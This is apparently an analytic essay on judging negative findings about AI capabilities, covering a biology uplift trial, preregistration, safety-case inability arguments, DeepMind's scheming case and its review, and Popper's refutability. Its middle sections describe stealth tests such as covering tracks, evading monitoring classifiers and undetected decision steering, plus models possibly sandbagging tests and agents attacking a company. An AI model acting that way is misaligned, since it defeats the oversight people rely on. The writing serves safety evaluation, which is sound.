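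For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

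The primary *endpoint*, the outcome the researchers had named in advance as decisive, was finishing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished all three (p = 0.759). The risk ratio, which is the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

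For the difference between the two rates, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The verdict then depends on the claim:

| Claim about people with these AI models | What the trial shows | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are five times as likely to finish the core tasks | The ratio is probably below 2.62 | Refuted |
| Their chance of finishing is at least 20 points higher | The gain is probably below about 7 points | Refuted |
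| They are twice as likely to finish | The interval for the ratio includes 2 | Undecided |
| They do about as well as others, within 20% either way | The interval goes far beyond 0.8 and 1.2 | Undecided |

A doubling survives and a 20-point gain doesn't because so few people finished without AI. Doubling 6.6% adds less than seven points.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the *odds* of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. They would have needed roughly 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of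 the rate.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that there is an 85.5% chance it helps at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the primary endpoint by coincidence.) They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the primary one.

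Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through successive steps and an early lead would carry over into later ones.

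How reassuring this is depends on the smallest effect that would matter. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, says that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is a fair reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one way to put a number on "large". Its forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 trial rules out a fivefold uplift for the models it used, but this is less reassuring to anyone who would also worry about a twofold uplift.

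The trial is weak evidence about more skilled people or later models. Participants got four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to look at. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so the beginners' lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a claim about their uplift needs its own trial. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate the effects outside the laboratory.

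### Testing many claims at once

Researchers who run many tests will get some wrong answers by chance. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates that with ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests.

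*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into computer programs, ran 20 tests, so it used a significance threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Three p-values were below 0.05, but only one, 0.00125, was below the corrected threshold.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for multiple testing for evaluators who test several dangerous capabilities at once, while Vaccaro and colleagues want such corrections kept lenient because strict ones can hide real risks. The two positions are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test assumes that the capability is present until the failures show otherwise, so a correction makes it harder to clear the model. For example, if an evaluator tests ten capabilities at a threshold of 1%, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean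 trials needed for each from 299 to 528. An ordinary uplift trial assumes that there is no effect until the data show one, so the same correction makes it harder to detect a danger.

A developer who makes the single claim that all ten capabilities are absent doesn't need the correction. That claim requires passing all ten tests, and if even one capability is present, the chance of passing the test for it is already at most 5%.

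### Why researchers must fix the rule beforehand

A 5% error rate is a property of the whole procedure, including what the researchers would have done if the results had been different. If they choose the decision rule after seeing the data, the real error rate can be much higher than 5%, and usually nobody can calculate it.

Suppose S completes three of its 20 tasks, which leaves the 30% claim undecided. A critic could then say that the developer obviously meant 35%. The chance of three or fewer successes at that rate is 4.4%, so this claim is refuted. If S completes only two tasks, the 30% claim is refuted with a p-value of 3.5%. But a defender could say that 25% was always the sensible standard, which raises the p-value to 9.1% and leaves the claim undecided. Both thresholds are reasonable, but the critic and the defender each chose one because of the verdict it gives.

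Choosing the endpoint afterwards works the same way. Hong and colleagues had one primary endpoint and four secondary ones, and they analysed each for all participants and again for the 128 who attended nearly every session. Among those 128, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells, with success rates of 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). If the researchers had been free to choose their endpoint after seeing the results, they could have reported either that AI helps beginners in the laboratory or that it doesn't. Because they had registered a primary endpoint, readers know which result the trial was designed to test.

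Changing a plan isn't always wrong. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original amount, which was unrealistic with the supplies they had provided. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

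The significance level also has to be fixed before the test. As a result, Chugg (2026) points out, p-values of 0.04 and 0.000001 lead to the same decision under a 5% rule. The researchers testing S can't claim a 0.1% error rate after seeing their p-value of 0.0008. They can report the upper bound of 13.9% and the likelihood ratio alongside the verdict to show how far S fell short. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* similarly reports how far each test cleared or missed its threshold, so readers can recognise a near miss.

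Registering a rule doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested a theory that longer reasoning makes language models less accurate on questions where they can't tell how reliable their own evidence is. Under the registered rule, the theory would be confirmed if the predicted effect had a probability above 95% and accuracy fell by more than six percentage points, and falsified if the opposite effect had a probability above 95%. The estimated fall was 17.3 points, so the theory passed. But a very precise estimate near zero would have led to neither verdict, even though it would count heavily against the theory. A third condition, that the theory also fails if the data exclude a fall of six points or more, would have covered this case.

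Publishing the rule can be a problem for sensitive studies, since a detailed plan for measuring how much an AI system helps with a dangerous task may reveal how to do the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute keep a private register of plans, with independent experts reviewing each one before data collection begins.

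## Inability arguments in AI safety cases

The developer of S hopes that it will succeed when researchers test whether it can repair software, but usually hopes that it will fail when they test whether it can plan a cyberattack, because failure is evidence that S is safe to release. Developers can present this evidence in a *safety case*, defined as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

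A safety case in a common format has three parts. The claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "S cannot break into a hospital's network". The evidence might be S's test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that current safety practices leave the argument implicit.

An *inability argument* is an argument that a system is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one, in which the developer claims that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer splits this claim into capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system hasn't crossed them. The two main alternatives are a *control* argument, that oversight and restrictions would stop the system from causing harm, and an *alignment* argument, that the system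 wouldn't try.

An inability argument must show that a system cannot do something, so an undecided result does not support one. If S fails eight times to plan a cyberattack and it is still undecided whether S can plan one, the developer has no inability argument yet. The same result for software repair, by contrast, would leave the claim that S can repair software unrefuted.

### Direct and indirect forms

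In a direct inability argument, the developer tests the system on the harmful task and the system fails. Developers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they use *proxy tasks*, which are safe substitutes. The cyberattack template comes close to a direct argument. The developer describes how the model might lead to harm, derives proxy tasks from that description, specifies the conditions under which the model attempts them, and connects the results to the claim. For example, a developer might build a practice network with the same weaknesses as a hospital's and give S a week to get in.

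In an indirect inability argument, the developer shows that the system lacks a skill that the harmful task requires:

1. Every way in which S could cause harm H in this deployment requires skill K.
2. S lacks K.
3. Therefore S cannot cause H in this deployment.

This argument is valid, and it can cover harms that nobody could safely test directly. Premise 2 is an ordinary negative finding. To establish it, the developer has to show that the test tasks measure K, that S fails them, and that S would also lack K in deployment.

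Premise 1 is harder to establish because testing S can't rule out other ways to cause the harm. Suppose a developer argues that S can't steal from a company because theft would require forging a manager's approval, and S fails every forgery test. S might still persuade a manager to approve a payment, find a working approval code in a shared folder, or use a tool already authorised to make payments. A dishonest employee or a second AI system might do the forging.

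Suppose reviewers of the case are 80% sure of premise 1 and 99% sure of premise 2. The chance that at least one premise is false could be as high as 21%, so the argument only supports 79% confidence in the conclusion. Unlimited testing of S could make them certain of premise 2, but this would only raise the figure to 80%.

### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an indirect inability argument about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing objectives that conflict with the developer's intentions. They applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro as used inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of outside reviewers, describes and criticises the argument.

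Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes *situational awareness* as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the deployment setting, and *stealth* as the ability to get around basic oversight. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that this model lacked at least one of the two.

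DeepMind supported the first premise partly by comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited what it called expert consensus.

It tested stealth with five tasks. The reviewers judged how much each one contributed to the argument:

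| Stealth task | What the model has to do | The reviewers' judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover your tracks | Find an opportunity for subversion, then alter or delete the traces | Real support for the claim |
| Classifier evasion | Phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring program misses it | Real support for the claim |
| Strategic rule breaking | Break rules unnoticed during a long task | Limited, since weak planning would also cause failure |
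| Oversight pattern | Recognise a pattern in the oversight | Weak evidence against the claim |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person's decision without being detected | Weak evidence against the claim |

On the last task, the models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.

Most of the eleven situational awareness tasks had the model act as an agent on a Linux computer. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its assignment without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and getting information from logs.

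DeepMind judged that a model lacked top human-level stealth if it did worse than human participants. For situational awareness, DeepMind set a threshold pass rate. It called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to treat the human results with caution.

*Gemini 2.5* reports that the model had no successes in 50 trials on eight of the eleven situational awareness tasks and low success rates on three of the five stealth tasks. The report describes the model's situational awareness as poor and its stealth as moderate, so the inability argument depends more on the situational awareness tests.

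If DeepMind ran each task 50 times, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate on each of those eight tasks is 5.8%. This is good evidence that the model doesn't do these tasks reliably. But a model with a 1% success rate would still have about a 60% chance of failing all 50 trials. Occasional success matters here because DeepMind's formal claim was that the model *could not* cause severe harm.

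### The external review

The review team spent about four person-months on the case and published its findings in April 2026. The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and releasing the tests. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they held it to the stricter standard for deployment.

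The reviewers listed 20 *defeaters*, meaning reasons to doubt a step of the argument. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them. Nine concern the tests and can be sorted by the four requirements for a refutation. The other eleven concern the premise that the model needs both skills:

| What the defeaters concern | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 2 | The claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming; DeepMind mainly tested the model without the software used in deployment |
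| Counterfactual | 2 | A capable model might also have failed, because of poor elicitation or because it recognised the tests and held back |
| Support | 3 | The stealth tasks are unlike sabotaging code or research; the situational awareness tasks are narrow and miss what a model could learn over many sessions |
| Decision rule | 2 | DeepMind set the pass rate arbitrarily; the human results are few and noisy |
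| Necessity of the skills | 11 | Somebody may give the model the information it needs; a fast model may act before anyone can respond; oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumed |

DeepMind could therefore fix every problem with its tests and still have eleven objections to answer.

The reviewers' main counterexamples to the necessity premise are accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

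The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to DeepMind's broad claim because it shows that employees under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm. (The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, so Knight Capital does not qualify.) But it is weaker evidence about scheming, because the CrowdStrike employees were not hiding anything, and a scheming model would have to get a deliberately harmful change past the same checks. Still, the outage shows that one such change could be enough to cause severe harm, and that it would only have to look like an ordinary mistake.

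The reviewers also object that DeepMind had to show only that the model lacked one of the two skills. If you are 90% sure that it lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and these judgements are independent, you can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But if either skill alone would be enough to cause harm, the developer has to show that the model lacks both, and you can be only 81% sure of that. The reviewers recommend requiring developers to show that both are absent. The judgements probably aren't independent, because a model that recognised one set of tests and held back might well do the same on the other.

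The reviewers assessed how well the results supported the claim by weighing them under rival hypotheses, as Sober recommends. They found moderate support for concluding that the model doesn't reliably show these behaviours *on these tasks*, but only weak support for concluding that it lacks the skills in deployment.

An invented example shows why the support is weak. Suppose a model without situational awareness would always fail the configuration-file tasks, and a model with it would still fail 80% of the time because it gives up too early or uses the tools badly. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the skill should lower that estimate only to about 44% after seeing it fail. Failures on nine versions of the same task don't add much evidence if the same weakness causes them all.

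The reviewers model the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. They think DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself. Memory could let a model learn about its surroundings gradually, and the software around it could combine a series of innocent-looking actions into a harmful one.

Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the review began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft. The reviewers understood from this that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This suggests the wording wasn't careless, but it makes the argument depend even more on oversight that DeepMind had described only in general terms.

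### The proposal to drop the inability branch

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether a customer could reuse DeepMind's argument. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the review. The paper's example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, which builds robots that work alongside people and wants Gemini 2.5 to write some of its code. RobotCorp requires less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, and counts any death or any loss above $10 million as unacceptable.

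DeepMind's argument was a poor fit because it covered only severe harm from use inside Google, and its defeaters were still unresolved. Barrett and colleagues also argue that it was a control argument rather than an inability argument, because a model needs the stealth of a highly skilled human only if somebody is watching it closely. A customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight.

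Their safety case for RobotCorp has three branches for the risk that a scheming model sabotages the robots' code. The first is DeepMind's inability argument. The second relies on physical limits that the robot's software cannot override, and the third on checks that catch harmful code before it enters the product. Of the 18 defeaters they list for the whole case, 11 concern inability, four concern control and three concern the case's structure. They conclude that there is "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and expect to remove it from a future version.

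This is sensible for RobotCorp because the case allows scheming a probability of only 1 in 40,000 over the three months, and a few hundred test runs can't establish a probability anywhere near that low. But the control branches are unproven too, since most of the evidence for them doesn't exist yet, so Barrett and colleagues changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the model to whether to fund further work on the controls.

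The tests are still useful after the branch is dropped. They help the engineers who design the code checks estimate what kind of opponent the checks must stop. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish capability results in a form that customers can use to make this estimate.

The proposal also does not apply to every system. Barrett and colleagues say that an inability case that does not rely on assumptions about oversight would be very useful to customers. They doubt developers will be able to make one for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company that sorts invoices with a small model that has no other tools may still have a very good inability argument.

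### What "threshold not reached" means

Developers often report negative findings by saying that a model has not reached a threshold they defined themselves. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. A model reaches the first level for scheming if it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model did not reach this level because it didn't perform competently enough on both the stealth and the situational awareness tests.

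Under that definition, a model has not reached the level only if the developer can rule out the danger. An inconclusive result should therefore count as reaching the level. Weak performance on a narrow set of tasks may refute the claim that the model is reliably stealthy, but it is not enough to rule out the danger.

The second level applies when the developer can't detect or rule out the risk even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model did not reach this level either, on the grounds that the second level is strictly higher than the first. This reasoning is valid but adds no evidence, so the second verdict is unsupported if the first is wrong.

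The verdicts also aren't based on a firm decision rule. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. According to Google DeepMind, a new version followed on 17 April 2026. That version has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness.

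Zvi writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains for a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on its tests of AI research and misalignment, but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify. He complains that Google gave only a quick summary.

A model's inconsistency is more reassuring when its failed attempts are likely to be caught. Suppose a model that tries to get around its oversight succeeds 20% of the time, gets caught 40% of the time, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught, it has a one in three chance of succeeding. If it were never caught, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer who relies on inconsistency should therefore also report how often failed attempts are caught.

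### Why negative findings expire

An aircraft's safety case stays largely stable until someone changes the design, but Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems don't stay fixed. Their behaviour can change with further training, new prompts or new surrounding software, and a supplier may update a model without telling the firm that uses it.

These changes are especially likely to undermine a negative finding because most of them add something to the system. A better tool added in May might let S break into the practice network after failing in April, but it probably wouldn't take that ability away if S already had it.

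Better elicitation can also overturn a finding of inability, as when training on one demonstration exposed the ability that Oak's auditors had missed. A developer that adopts a better elicitation method therefore has to retest the models it has already cleared.

Customers also want many of the abilities that would undermine the DeepMind safety case. The reviewers observe that planning, creativity and understanding what people believe make a model more useful but also help it act stealthily. DeepMind was therefore working to improve abilities whose absence its safety case relied on. Tests of stealth also stop being reliable once a model is stealthy enough to defeat them.

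DeepMind extended its case to "immediate successors" within four months. It also used *alert thresholds*, set below the critical levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. This works only if the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is larger than the progress models make between tests. Suppose the critical level is a 50% success rate, success rates double every four months, and the company tests every six months. A rate can then grow by a factor of about 2.8 between tests, so the alert threshold should be no higher than about 18%.

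A score of zero is harder to act on because, as with Lam-Muir's small model, it doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding.

The reviewers want a safety case to name the events that require a new assessment. Their examples are model updates, sudden gains in capability, changes in how widely people use the system and new information about threats. Different events call for different work:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
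| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model version or further training | Whether the system still lacks the skill | The capability tests |
| A new tool, memory or surrounding software | Whether the system still lacks the skill, and whether it still needs it | The tests with the addition in place, and the search for other routes to harm |
| Wider permissions, new users or weaker oversight | Whether the system still needs the skill | The search for other routes to harm |
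| A better elicitation method | Whether the old tests would have revealed the skill | The tests on systems already in use |
| An accident or near miss | Whatever the incident contradicts | That part of the argument first |
| The expiry date of the case | Everything in it | The whole assessment |

Developers also have to decide what a system may do while they retest it. In RobotCorp's safety case, the agent loses the right to add code to the product whenever the model version, the surrounding software or the permissions change. It may only propose code changes until the new version passes.

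## Whether these requirements make capability claims impossible to refute

A new tool or a better prompt can overturn a finding that S lacks some ability. That is a good reason to retest S, but it also lets anyone defending a capability claim explain away each failure. For example, S fails 20 tasks, and the defender blames the grader. The researchers confirm that the grader works, so the defender blames the prompt. When S still fails with a new prompt, the defender blames the tools, and when it fails with new tools, the choice of tasks. If every failure might have some other cause, no negative result can refute the claim, and the conditions for a refutation start to look like a list of excuses.

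Physicists can also explain away negative results. The website MantlePlumes reprints part of a story by the philosopher Imre Lakatos in which a planet strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A physicist blames the pull of an unseen planet. Nobody finds one, so he proposes that a cloud hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. A second satellite finds no field, but still nobody counts the result against Newton, and either someone thinks of another excuse or everyone forgets the matter.

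### Claims that no search can refute

The objection is partly right, because some capability claims are impossible to refute. Karl Popper's example, reproduced in a forum thread by Pelle (2019), *Karl Popper*, is the claim that some finite sequence of Latin couplets, recited in the right way at the right time and place, makes the Devil appear. One success would prove it. But if a thousand people recite a thousand poems and the Devil doesn't appear, they may have used the wrong poem or the wrong tone of voice. Popper believed the claim was false, but he thought no observation could refute it.

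The claim "There is a prompt that makes S break into a hospital's network" has the same form. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many of them. Even if prompts must be exactly 100 tokens long, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ of them, so researchers could never try more than a negligible share.

Popper added that in an infinite universe such a statement is almost certain to be true. His point also applies to language models, because a model that gives every token some small chance will eventually produce a working attack, as the random program UNIFORM would. The unlimited claim is then true of nearly every such model, so it doesn't distinguish S from the others.

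One way to make the claim testable is to limit it. A commenter in the same thread proposed that empirical statements should cover only a finite, closed range of cases. Researchers could settle the claim "one of these 500 prompts works at least half the time" in an afternoon. The other way is to add a theory about where to look. Popper's example was the element hafnium, which chemists failed to find until Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. Similarly, someone who thinks that S fails only because the tasks are too long is predicting that S will succeed on shorter versions, which researchers can test.

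### Telling a repair from an evasion

Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their theories from awkward results, and he wanted to know when they are right to. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a change to a theory progressive if it predicts something new and unexpected, and observation then confirms at least part of the prediction. Otherwise the change is degenerating. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, gives the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to calculate correctly that a comet would return in 72 years. In a degenerating research programme, people invent explanations only to fit facts they already know.

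According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper similarly allowed scientists to save a theory by changing an auxiliary hypothesis, as long as they aimed to make new predictions that could turn out false.

A reasonable repair can still be wrong. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain the odd motion of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune after he calculated where it should be. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain the odd motion of Mercury. As The World (2016) recounts, Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein later explained Mercury's motion. Astronomers couldn't have known beforehand which proposal was right. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy* makes the general point that it is never clear whether to change the auxiliary assumptions or the main theory. But both proposals could be refuted,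 because each specified where to look for the planet.

The excuses for S can face the same test:

| What the defender blames | What should follow if the excuse is right |
| --- | --- |
| The grader | It also rejects correct solutions written by people |
| The prompt | With a prompt the defender chooses, S completes at least 30% of 20 new tasks |
| Refusal training | S succeeds at harmless tasks that need the same skills |
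| "S wasn't at its best" | Nothing |

OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness was a good defense against a negative result because it implied that GPT-5.6 Sol would score higher with different settings, and Sol did. Lawsen's suggestion that models were choosing to stop early on the Tower of Hanoi was also testable, but the evidence supported it less well.

Repairs are easier to test if researchers look for a specific cause of a failure. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper on language models in social science, warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from a single failure. It advises researchers to work through a list of possible root causes and publish what they find. The list includes the possibility that the task is beyond the model, which a defender of S is likely to leave out.

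A defender can still avoid refutation by repeatedly demanding retests, even if every excuse is checkable. Suppose S actually completes 5% of the tasks. A test of 20 tasks refutes the 30% claim about 92% of the time. But if the defender demands five retests, there is about a one in three chance that at least one fails to refute the claim, and the defender will cite that one. If the retests all use the same conditions, researchers should pool them, and five successes in 100 runs would easily refute the claim. If each retest uses a new prompt, the defender should use practice tasks to choose the best prompt and then run one final test with it.

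Lakatos held that a theory is falsified only when a better one replaces it, and that new programmes may need decades to produce results. He was describing large programmes such as Newtonian physics, where many adjustable assumptions surround a few central laws. He agreed that one black swan can falsify "all swans are white", though he thought such cases too trivial to count as science. "S completes at least 30% of the tasks in F" is trivial in the same sense, so his argument doesn't protect it from quick refutation. The idea that language models will one day do all software work is more like a programme, and 20 failures by S shouldn't be enough to reject it.

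### "Not established" or absent?

Researchers who agree that a test was sound can still disagree about what a negative result shows. Eftekharizadeh, who looked inside language models for signs that their explanations use the real causes of their answers, holds that a negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because each experiment alters one place in the model, by one method and at one strength, and measures the effect at one point. The influence could run through another part of the model or take a form the method can't detect. Under this deliberately asymmetric rule, a negative result is never treated as a finding of absence, while a positive result counts only if it survives a control.

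Eftekharizadeh's later results give this caution some support. After three models had failed to meet the standard, a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it for one of the two kinds of alteration. (Even that pass is doubtful, because the alterations under test were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control ones.)

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi take the opposite view, that researchers can certify the absence of a dangerous capability if the claim states a success rate and the conditions.

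*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a certificate. It limits the rate of wrong answers, but the same mathematics can put an upper limit on successes. A model may answer a question without help only if the researchers can certify that its error rate stays below a stated maximum. With a maximum of 20%, the procedure certified three combinations of model and question set and refused all the others. One certified model answered 99.8% of the questions in ARC (a set of science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI-3) and got 8.1% of them wrong. With a maximum of 10%, the procedure certified none of the combinations.

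These certificates hold only under the test's conditions. When the researchers chose a confidence threshold for a smaller model on ARC and applied it to a different set of questions, the model's error rate was about 31%.

The two positions are mostly about different claims. Eftekharizadeh asks whether *any* route exists inside the model, while Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask about a rate. For a single route, Eftekharizadeh's data come close to a certificate. In one model, erasing the internal trace of the added sentence had no detectable effect on the explanation, and the interval ruled out any effect larger than about 0.3% of the effect of changing the sentence itself. An evaluator who has shown that S succeeds less than 14% of the time with one prompt can still accept that another prompt might work better.

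Some disagreement remains about what we can infer about untested routes from failures on tested ones. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes a middle position it calls the Robustness Strategy. If a model has a capability, it should succeed on every type of task for which that capability is enough. If small changes to the task make it fail, we should lower our confidence that it has the capability. How much depends on how similar the untested routes are to the tested ones.

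I agree with the certifiers when there is a population to sample from. For example, researchers can randomly sample prompts that real users have typed and set an upper bound on how often such prompts work. Nobody has a comparable list of the possible pathways inside a language model, so Eftekharizadeh is right to conclude only "not established".

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) argues that an easy-to-run check on a model's answers can bring out a latent capability, but that no amount of checking can supply one the model lacks. This theoretical result might one day make a failure under such checking stronger evidence that the capability is absent. But the argument assumes that the model can act on the feedback, and the paper verified its theorems with exact arithmetic rather than with trained models.

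People who worry about misuse often want to know that nobody will get S to attack a hospital, and neither position can establish that. Researchers can instead make a claim about the people doing the searching. Suppose they pick 20 teams at random from the kind of people they worry about, each team spends a month trying to make S break in, and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed is then 13.9%. If ten more such teams try after release, the chance that at least one succeeds could still be as high as 78%.

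### "The Refutability Gap"

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many published claims about AI reasoning fail Popper's requirement as they stand. The claims in question are that language models have discovered new science or shown human-level general intelligence. Mossel has four complaints and proposes remedies, which leave some gaps:

| Complaint | Remedy | What is still missing |
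| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders can't search the training data, so a "discovery" may be a copy | Publish the data with a search tool | A way to find the same idea in other words or another language |
| Companies keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment | Publish the training algorithm and the model | How often the model should succeed when others try |
| Reports leave out the conversation, so readers can't tell who had the ideas | Publish the full transcript | How the model would have done without the researchers' hints |
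| Reports omit failed attempts and what the researchers could have done without AI | List the people involved, their effort and their main resources | The failed attempts themselves, and a comparison group |

The first complaint is about access more than logic. A single document containing the proof would refute the claim "This proof appears nowhere in the training data," but outsiders aren't allowed to search the data for one.

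The missing success rate is more serious. Suppose a company reports that its model proved a theorem and publishes everything Mossel asks for. Ten other groups then run the same model on the same prompts and all fail. Their failures don't refute the claim that the model proved the theorem once. If the company had instead claimed that the model succeeds in half of its attempts, ten failures would have a probability of about 0.1% and would be strong evidence against the claim.

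Mossel's remedies would make these claims much easier to check, but wouldn't be enough to make the claims refutable. They are also stricter than some claims require. Companies are unlikely to publish their best models and all their data, and publishing a model that can plan cyberattacks would create a bigger problem than it solved. An independent auditor could instead search the data privately and keep a frozen copy of the model. Kirgis and colleagues avoided much of the novelty problem more simply, by taking their questions from unpublished papers.

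Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that a result should come with its author's best attempt to falsify it. Their concern is that AI agents analysing existing data can produce plausible findings with almost no effort. To demonstrate this, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

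These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its interval per single unit, from −0.0050 to +0.0060. Per 10 units that is −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to confirm or refute the first. Still, someone who read only one agent's conclusion would have seen only the answer that agent was instructed to reach.

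Fa and Culjak's proposal includes an actual attempt to make the claim fail, which Mossel's list lacks. The obvious weakness is that the submitting author decides what counts as a best attempt. They partly address this by encouraging reviewers to attack the submission with their own agents.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a salesman tells a hospital that S can break into a protected network, so it would be good at testing the hospital's defences. A safety researcher warns the government that S can break into a protected network. If they mean the same version of S, the same tasks and the same success rate, they are making the same claim about what S can do. But the hospital would miss out on a useful tool if it wrongly rejected the salesman's claim, while wrongly rejecting the researcher's warning could lead to the loss of the hospital's patient records.

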